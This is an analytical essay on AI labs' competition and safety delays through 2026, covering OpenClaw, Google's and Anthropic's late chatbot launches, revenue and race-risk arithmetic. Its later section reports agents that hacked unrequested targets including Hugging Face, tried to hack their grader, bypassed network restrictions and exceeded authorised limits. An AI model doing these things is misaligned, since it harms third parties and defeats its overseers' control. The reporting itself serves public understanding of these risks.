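In September, almost ten months after OpenClaw's first release, the security firm Trail of Bits finished auditing it under an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of them of high severity and none critical, and says the project fixed all those it could act on. One lesson was that an agent must lose access as soon as its owner withdraws permission, even in the middle of a long task. The audit is better evidence of improvement than the project's own account, though OpenAI also employs Steinberger. In November, Perry still thought OpenClaw brought major security challenges (*OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, 2026).

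### The safer versions

It is hard to name a large company that had an agent like OpenClaw ready and held it back for safety. According to Xataka, OpenAI was already selling its own agent, ChatGPT Agent, when OpenClaw appeared. Apple promised in 2024 that Siri would soon understand what was happening across a user's apps, but the new version did not reach the public until autumn 2026. Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that Apple blamed engineering problems and bugs, so the delay is poor evidence that Apple was being careful.

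Companies started offering safer versions once OpenClaw was popular. In February the owner of ai.com, a web address that had cost $70 million, announced a secure version of OpenClaw that required no technical skill. Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name, and suspected that the product didn't exist yet.

NVIDIA presented NemoClaw in March, less than four months after Steinberger's first release. It installs OpenClaw along with language models that can run on the customer's own machine and OpenShell, software meant to run the agent more securely. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, keeps agents in separate containers. Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally by May, three months after Nadella's remark about a virus. It then announced Microsoft Scout, an agent for businesses that uses OpenClaw's technology and has its own identity and stricter controls.

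In the drone dialogue, Coral warned that a careless company can copy a careful one's methods and skip the precautions. With OpenClaw, the copying went the other way. Its licence lets anyone reuse the code, so NVIDIA and Microsoft could start with a working product and add protection. They did not need the years or the huge resource advantage that a careful entrant might need to build everything itself, but they may have inherited some of OpenClaw's flaws.

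Google, Perplexity and Meta launched personal agents too, Meta's in September, and OpenAI introduced "dots", which work around the clock on OpenAI's servers. OpenClaw users can choose their own model, change the code and keep the agent on their own machine. Xataka points out that the big companies' versions often require expensive subscriptions and raise doubts about privacy. They are not necessarily much safer, either. Running an agent on a company's servers can keep it away from the files on a user's computer, but it doesn't stop the agent from being misled by a hostile email.

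### Why people lost interest

Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's weekly downloads through npm, a common way to install such software, peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Visits to the project's GitHub page fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to less than 10 million.

In its summer announcement, the foundation instead claimed that 4.5 million new "claws" appeared every week, but it didn't explain how they were counted. One person can run several agents, and people can install OpenClaw without npm, so both accounts may be accurate. But the foundation had an obvious reason to choose a flattering measure, and Techzine also found that stars and website traffic had levelled off since March.

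OpenClaw's decline seems to have had more to do with cost and difficulty of use than with security. Huxiu attributes much of it to Anthropic, which stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw. Costs doubled for customers who switched to paying per use. Capelouto blames the difficult set-up and the running costs, and Techzine suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic won users over with similar products that were easier to use and cheaper.

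Some of the interest moved to Hermes, another open agent, from the AI company Nous Research. In late August, Hermes was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week and OpenClaw about 800, though OpenClaw still had more in total (388,000 to 239,000). Like OpenClaw, Hermes can run on users' own machines, so its growth does not clearly benefit the more restricted products.

We don't have comparable figures for NemoClaw, Scout, Meta's agent or OpenAI's dots, so we can't tell whether the safer agents have overtaken OpenClaw or gained customers because of its failures.

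The nearest evidence covers all agents together and suggests that few people use them to buy things. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that customers booked 320 million Uber rides themselves in the week of Halloween 2026, while agents booked four. DoorDash received several hundred orders from agents, and Airbnb's chief executive called their share of bookings negligible. These numbers don't include the email and file work that made OpenClaw popular. Uber's finance chief gave a reason unrelated to security. People can book a ride in about 50 seconds, so an agent saves them very little time.

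## ChatGPT ships first: how Google and Anthropic fell behind and caught up

Google and Anthropic each had a working internal chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude. Neither was on general release, and ChatGPT became the world's best-known AI product while both companies developed competing products. By the summer of 2026, Google's models were competing for first place, and Anthropic had a higher revenue run rate than OpenAI.

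OpenAI wasn't simply a careless rival. While ChatGPT was attracting its first users, the company was spending about six months testing GPT-4, a stronger model, before releasing it in March 2023.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and Google immediately used it to improve its search engine. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google's LaMDA model had been an early version of ChatGPT. Google presented a restricted form of LaMDA in May 2022, in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

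According to Pichai, Google restricted the app because it had no complete version of LaMDA trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. The version he saw was too toxic to release. He also thinks Google may have set itself a higher standard than other companies did because it was used to measuring the quality of search results.

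Google's managers put more weight on reputation when they spoke to employees in December 2022. An employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of reputational risk, according to a CNBC report repeated by Entrepreneur. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that Google worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. The same month, James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke publicly of an "extraordinary range of risks", according to *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022).

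Google's fear for its reputation was reasonable, because it had far more to lose from a wrong answer than a small startup did. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot Google built on LaMDA, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

RLHF makes a model less offensive and also more useful, as it did with InstructGPT, so its absence was both a safety problem and a product problem for Google. OpenAI therefore reached the market first partly because it had done more of this alignment work on its product than Google had.

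Google also underestimated the demand. Pichai thinks OpenAI may have had a useful signal from its work with GitHub, because each new model improved more obviously at writing code than at ordinary conversation. Even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT quietly, seems to have been surprised by its success.

Safety was thus one of several reasons for Google's delay, and probably not the main one. According to NDTV, Pichai said in another interview that the chatbot still had many problems and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. On Cheeky Pint, he suggested about nine months. Google opened Bard to the public in less than four months, a week before Pichai discussed it in the podcast interview *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023).

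If nine months is roughly right, competition more than halved the time Google gave itself. About two weeks after Bard opened, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that people could easily trick the chatbot into producing misinformation (Fortune, 2023). The same article quotes Pichai's promise to "be bold and ship things" while remaining very responsible. Google had evidently decided to accept some of the faults that had worried it in December.

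### Why Anthropic withheld Claude

Anthropic's decision is a better example of care because Claude already worked. The company had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reports that the team was in awe of its new chatbot, but that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, chose to keep testing its safety instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

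According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

This account suggests that Anthropic was less worried about what Claude might do than about how other companies would react to it. Amodei made the same point in February 2026, when, according to NDTV, he said he had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI had started the race, he saw no reason to keep waiting.

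Anthropic gave all of these explanations after ChatGPT's success, and it benefits from looking principled. It also had not hidden Claude completely, since selected partners and researchers could use it in late 2022, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*.

It isn't certain that Anthropic could have sold Claude to millions of people that year. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that the founders had no idea at the start how they would make money. Amodei doesn't mention the cost of computing power as a reason for waiting, but 50 people would have struggled to run a service as popular as ChatGPT became. Still, Anthropic had a working product and a good reason to sell it, but held it back.

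Amodei believes the world "gained a few months" from his decision to withhold Claude from the public. The gain can hardly have been more than three months, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT three months after that decision. It may have been smaller, since some people who follow the two companies suspect that OpenAI's staff had already heard about Claude. If so, withholding it did not reduce the competitive pressure on OpenAI. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut."

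### What the delay cost

Google and Anthropic each released a rival within four months of ChatGPT, but they took much longer to build a model that people considered one of the best.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chatbot working internally | By May 2022 | Spring or summer 2022 |
| Released its first rival to ChatGPT | Bard, March 2023 (under 4 months after ChatGPT) | Claude, March 2023 (under 4 months) |
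| Opened a chatbot to the general public | Bard, March 2023 (under 4 months) | Claude 2, July 2023 (over 7 months) |
| Reached the frontier | Gemini 2.5, March 2025 (about 28 months) | Claude 3, March 2024 (about 15 months) |

The last row depends on individual judgements. Pichai picked Gemini 2.5 as the model that convinced outsiders, and Perrigo wrote that Claude 3 was the most capable public system by some measures.

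The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, so many people were already in the habit of using it before they could try Bard or Claude. Perrigo thinks withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and says it probably gave away the lead in consumer AI.

Anthropic has never recovered that lead. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while news reports put Claude's at tens of millions. By the summer of 2026 ChatGPT had reached a billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

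Anthropic's delay of a few months can't explain the whole difference. Google had a famous name and billions of existing users, and Bard still didn't displace ChatGPT. Anthropic also focused on business customers, which would have left it with fewer ordinary users even if it had launched first.

Amol Avasare, who leads growth at Anthropic, told Lenny's Newsletter that the company had lacked OpenAI's first-mover advantage and called its progress since then "a complete miracle." Anthropic responded in part by letting people import what ChatGPT has remembered about them. This makes switching easier for someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their job and family and would otherwise have to start again with Claude.

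### How Google caught up

Google had time to catch up because its search business kept earning money. Pichai admits that Google was behind on the most capable language models, but says it already had nearly everything it needed to do so. Google had announced its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2016, and was on the seventh version by 2025. It could also put new AI features into Search and YouTube, where people would find them without signing up for anything.

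Google then raised its annual capital expenditure, which goes mostly to data centres and equipment, from $30 billion to about $180 billion in 2026, according to Pichai. That is about $45 billion a quarter, more than two and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Only part of this is for Gemini, Google's main family of models, because the same data centres also run Search and YouTube and serve companies that rent computing power.

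Google designed Gemini from the start to handle images and sound as well as text. Pichai says this cost more at first but later became one of its strengths. As late as the spring of 2025, many investors thought chatbots would ruin Google's search business. That winter, however, Google's chatbot became much more popular and ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply, which contributed to OpenAI missing its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

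In the merchant drone calculation, a careful entrant that started six months late needed two to 16 times its rival's resources to finish on the same day. Google's capital expenditure in a single year was about 30 times the $1 billion deal OpenAI had signed with Microsoft a few years earlier, but Google still took more than two years to reach the frontier. It did not put all its resources into chatbots, and its managers could not have found out in early 2022 how many people wanted one, however much they spent.

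Google's recovery shows that a rich company can survive a late start. An equally cautious startup without a search business would have needed investors willing to support it for 28 months.

### How Anthropic caught up

Anthropic was such a startup, and it needed those investors. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion from Amazon, Google and others. Amazon has committed $8 billion in total, and its cloud business, the largest in the world, also sells Claude to its customers. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later.

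Anthropic spent much of this money on models for programmers. OpenAI had trained its first reasoning models, released in the autumn of 2024, to do well on problems from high-school programming competitions. A few months later, Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, a model aimed at the messier work that companies pay people to do, along with Claude Code, a tool for software developers. Many developers found OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, slow and clumsy, and OpenAI eventually changed it to work more like Claude Code.

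Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion in early 2025 and about $9 billion at the end of that year. It reached $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, growth that The Information credits to its coding tools. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. Over that year and a half, it doubled roughly every three months.

Anthropic did not have enough computers to serve all its customers. Claude Code suffered frequent outages in the spring of 2026, according to Mint. Anthropic has since committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure, PYMNTS reports. That is almost eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

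Its current business looks healthier than those commitments suggest. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power, which works out at about $9.9 billion of computing for $16.8 billion of revenue. It reported an adjusted profit for the second quarter in a row. (An adjusted profit leaves out some costs, and each company decides which.)

### Comparing the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

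Reports on the two companies often compare run rates, which can be based on a single good month, with booked revenue.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Less than $5.6 billion | Nearly three times Anthropic's | Booked revenue |
| July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Over $40 billion | Run rate |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | No comparable figure | Booked revenue |
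| Autumn 2026 | About $67 billion | Near $50 billion, or near $70 billion | Anthropic's booked quarter times four; OpenAI's reported run rate |

The first Anthropic figure follows from PYMNTS's statement that the company earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

The July comparison is the fairest because both figures are run rates for about the same time, and Anthropic's was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's. It is much less clear which company led in the autumn. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, which would leave Anthropic about a third ahead. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported almost $70 billion at the end of September, which would put OpenAI level or slightly ahead. OpenAI's booked revenue for the same quarter would show which company was ahead.

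Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Revenue rose by about half from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, compared with a quarterly rate of 140% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Opinion. PYMNTS puts the latest increase at 45%.

In September OpenAI also began to win back business customers with GPT-6 Astra. The model soon accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Those shares leave out anything else the two companies sold. But in one week that month, customers of OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

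### Did safety win the business customers?

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money." Anthropic was careful in 2022 and became the larger business four years later, which is consistent with that bet but doesn't prove it.

Some direct evidence for this comes from Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at Salesforce. He told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that public safety tests by independent organisations support that view. A hospital, for example, has good reason to prefer a model that is hard to trick into revealing patient records.

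Other customers chose Claude because it was better at a particular job. Figma, a design software company, had built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models but picked Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps, because Claude's code was "consistently impressive." Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some of its office software to Claude after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, tested many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes.

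Companies were willing to give a journalist these examples, but the examples don't show how common each reason was. A Menlo Ventures survey put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. The survey also measures how many businesses used Claude, not their reasons for using it.

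The timing suggests that trust was not the main cause of Anthropic's growth. The company had been known for its caution since 2022, but most of its growth came after it released Claude Code in 2025. Customers have also moved to alternatives that suited them better. Over the past year, Microsoft and Meta reduced their own use of Claude in favour of in-house systems to save money. Anthropic's caution has also lost it some goodwill, because some users disliked the guardrails on Fable 5.

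OpenAI's mistakes also helped Anthropic. OpenAI used scarce computing power on unsuccessful projects, including its video app Sora, while its relationship with Microsoft was getting worse and Meta was trying to hire its researchers. Fidji Simo, a senior executive who has since left, said the company had been distracted by "side quests." A rival that had stayed focused on programmers might have beaten Anthropic without any change in either company's safety policies.

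Anthropic also started with unusual talent. Its founders included people who had discovered that language models improve predictably as they grow, and who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Several of them left OpenAI over its attitude to risk, so Anthropic's advantage in talent is hard to separate from its concern about safety. That concern may have attracted good researchers even where customers didn't care about it. Anthropic also could not have trained its models without the capital from Amazon and Google.

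The disagreement is partly about what counts as safety. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says customers mainly want to know whether the model does what they asked. Even a careless developer does the safety work this reliability requires. A bank can test in a week whether Claude invents figures in a financial report, but it can't easily find out how well Anthropic guards against biological weapons.

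The evidence supports a more modest conclusion than Clark's, that a developer can do a lot of expensive safety work and still grow very quickly if its product is better at something customers will pay for. Claude was considerably more expensive than rival models in 2025, and businesses paid the difference for slightly better accuracy on important tasks. Showing that they also pay for safety would require finding customers who chose a safer model over one that was equally accurate and no more expensive.

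### How long a lead lasts

No developer now leads on capability for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability score and records which developer scores highest. The leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Because the top score changes hands often, missing the lead once is less serious, since another chance comes soon. But delaying a release also sets a developer back further. A developer that holds back a finished model for six months of safety work should expect the top score to change hands three or four times in the meantime. A model that would have been the best in the world in January may be unremarkable by July. The developer can regain its place by then only if it has kept working on its next model while testing the finished one.

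Customers switch much more slowly than the scores change. On OpenRouter, where programmers can easily change models, Anthropic stayed ahead of OpenAI for more than two and a half years. ChatGPT has had the most users of any chatbot for almost four years. The investors who spoke to Reuters expect the lead in capability to keep shifting, but some doubt that Astra threatens Anthropic much, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

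A careful developer can therefore lose the technical lead for a few weeks without losing its customers. Being late is much riskier when people are choosing that kind of product for the first time, as they were in the winter of 2022. Anthropic lost most of the consumer market that way, then won many business customers by releasing a good coding tool early.

### Should a careful lab join the race?

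In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argues that it has to build frontier models to do useful safety research. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems nearly as capable as people, and certain safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, somebody will have to study one to prove it.

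A university or a government institute could in principle do this research with another company's models. Anthropic replies that an organisation has to do good research and also know how to build the results into real products quickly. It concedes that its own work might speed up the release of dangerous technology and calls the choice a difficult trade-off.

Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company's description of this as "a calculated bet." Frazier thinks Amodei's views deserve attention but notes that Amodei has a large financial stake in them.

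Anthropic also hopes to influence its competitors, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top." In 2023 it promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. That is evidence of influence, although all of these promises were voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told Perrigo that the process could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive."

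Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. In his notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the *Core views* essay unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss incentives. He argues that the founders, investors and employees will all have strong reasons to go faster, and that the company needs to explain why it would resist that pressure. He also thinks the company should have considered how its actions would affect other labs.

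OpenAI's behaviour since then supports the critics. As Anthropic was catching up in December 2025, OpenAI's executives released GPT-5.2 over the objections of employees who wanted more time to improve it. When the executives heard that Anthropic was negotiating with Cerebras, a maker of fast chips, they rushed to sign their own deal. OpenAI has put pressure on Anthropic too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was so popular with programmers in July 2026 that Anthropic extended access to Fable to compete. In September, Anthropic was considering a new model to compete with Astra, though it was evaluating the new model's safety before deciding.

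OpenAI would have faced Google and Meta even if Anthropic had never existed, so Anthropic is responsible for only some of this hurry. A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a less careful developer would be the first to build a very dangerous system if Anthropic stayed out, with a probability *r* of catastrophe. If Anthropic enters, it has a chance *q* of getting there first, with a lower probability *c*. Its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk with Anthropic in the race is

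*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *d*

This is lower than *r*, the risk without Anthropic, if

*d* < *q*(*r* − *c*)

Suppose that *q* is one third and *r* is 30%. If Anthropic's care would halve the risk to 15%, entering reduces the total risk as long as the extra hurry adds less than five percentage points. If its care would reduce the risk only to 27%, the limit falls to one point. If other companies copy Anthropic's safety policies, *d* will be smaller and could be negative.

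Nobody knows the real values. Anthropic's defenders think its rivals would have gone almost as fast without it, and that it would be much safer than they are if it built such a system first. A critic can reject either claim. The second is harder to check in advance because it depends on how Anthropic would behave under the greatest pressure it has ever faced. In 2022, when it had 50 employees and little revenue to lose, it chose to wait. In February 2026, with far more at stake, it weakened its pledge to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate.

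## The slowdowns of 2026: what happens when one lab waits

Nine months after Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By then OpenAI had interrupted its own training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Neither company could make its rivals wait, and Google kept releasing new models in the meantime.

### Promises that depend on competitors

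Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

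There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's exception. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a careless company's model, they will use that one, so strict filters on another developer's model cost that developer sales without preventing many attacks. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional model of that kind adds to the risk of disaster.

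Both exceptions can also spread carelessness. Anthropic could carry on with inadequate safeguards whenever the race was close, and the race is usually close. One careless release could lead OpenAI to lower its standards, and another company could then use those lower standards as an excuse. To apply its exception fairly, OpenAI also needs to know how well its rivals protect their models. In November 2026 it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

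*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The article calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. The delays later in the year did not depend on rivals slowing down too.

### What OpenAI stopped

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet.

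Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Google's model hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra still reached its first customers on September 3 and won back business from Anthropic that month. It might have come out slightly earlier without the pause.

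A month later, OpenAI stopped much more of its work, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Accounts of the cause differ. OpenAI's report described an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

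Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later said this pause did real harm to the company's competitive position, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They didn't quantify the harm in that remark, and it can't be estimated from OpenAI's revenue, because reports of the company's run rate that autumn differ by about $20 billion. OpenAI also has a reason to emphasize what it gave up, because it is asking rivals to accept the same limits.

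News came out on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what the company had authorised it to do. According to KTVU, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI delayed the release for safety, but customers would also dislike an agent that did things they hadn't asked for, so a less careful company might have hesitated too.

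### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's longest delay of the year came before all of these. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company held back its Mythos model for four months, which Tech Trenches dates from February to June. Amodei thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Selected partners could use a preview from April.

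On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced another set of delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes the two main reasons, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the model's parameters, can run a copy of it. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced the company to wait, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

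Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse. Some launches slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had postponed its own staff's full use of one frontier model.

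Anthropic used the time to move more people to safety work. In recent months it had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). More than 100 others were now moving, including some of its most senior capabilities staff. The company had also begun to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

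| Delay | Reason | Length | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Safety | Four months | General release of Mythos | Use by selected partners from April |
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for one large run | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Agents that got past restrictions | No fixed end | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
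| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No fixed end | The release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra that autumn |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | The first stage of training its next model | Small-scale research and sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, general release | Better filters against misuse | Until the filters improve | Launches of new frontier models | Safety work and sales of existing models |

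Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's schedule. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But Anthropic was selling shares to the public that autumn, and its October 26 prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month." A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay was real.

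The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Five weeks later, the essay cited the same delay as an example of responsible conduct. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the delay could be responsible and still hurt the business.

Anthropic kept releasing products during this period: Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The company's most expensive precaution therefore affected a model that customers could not have bought that year.

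### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, he said, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

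A different developer takes the top capability score about every seven weeks, so a developer that delays a release by six weeks loses roughly one turn in the lead. The commercial loss may be smaller, because in Gan's model each month of delay multiplies a rival's odds of winning by only about 1.08.

A six-week delay also sets a lab back further than it did in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. At that speed, a lab that made no progress for six weeks would lose as much ground as it would have in 12 weeks a year before.

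But Anthropic's progress hasn't stopped. Its researchers can continue small experiments and use the results when pretraining begins, so the model that starts training in January may be better than the one planned for November. Moving more than 100 technical people to safety work could slow the company down, because it leaves fewer people to improve its models, and that loss will continue after January.

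If a new generation of models normally takes a year, a six-week delay adds about 12% to the schedule, well below Yudkowsky's 50%. But that figure understates how much time caution adds, because the delay covers only some of Anthropic's precautions. The company will also spend time testing the model later.

### Google's new models and Anthropic's customers

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Coding tools are Anthropic's most important product, so a better one from Google could seriously harm the company.

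Google was also using AI to speed up its own research. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build better ones, which can then help build the next. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs" of it. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains, Constantin reports.

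Anthropic's pretraining delay can't explain Neon's success. Google must have started work on Neon long before November. Pretraining is only the first stage of development, so the model Anthropic delayed would not have been on sale by then even without the delay. A programmer who switched to Neon in November was comparing it with Claude models that Anthropic had already released. Customers will probably not notice the delay until well into 2027.

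Anthropic could have lost customers much sooner by pausing general releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models, internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays."

An example with invented numbers separates the cost of waiting from the effect of a better rival product. Suppose Google's Neon takes $100 million a week in sales from Anthropic, and Anthropic has a stronger model ready that would win back $75 million of that. Holding the model for six weeks costs Anthropic $450 million. Anthropic would have lost the other $25 million a week even without the delay, because Google built a good product.

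Outsiders don't know how good Anthropic's unreleased models are, so they can't do this calculation with real figures. A day or a week of spending data wouldn't help much, because many programmers try a prominent new model as soon as it comes out and then return to the old one. It would be more useful to know how many customers stay with Neon after Anthropic resumes its releases.

Google may also have taken precautions it did not announce. Its releases show that it kept going while its rivals waited, but not how much testing it did first.

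### Why Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising a record $81 billion. The shares dipped below their $83 offer price the following week. On the day of Amodei's essay, they rose 15.9% to $106.45. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports in its headline that the shares jumped on the news.

Investors had several other reasons to buy that day. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Anyone who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay. And Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it built with Claude's help, which may have made Claude look more valuable. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News.

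The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders will immediately punish any company that admits to a delay. They might react differently to a longer delay or a fall in revenue.

### What a 14-day wait can do

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants people to have time to study each new model before it helps build its successor.

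One proposal was for the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it. He asks readers to imagine six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

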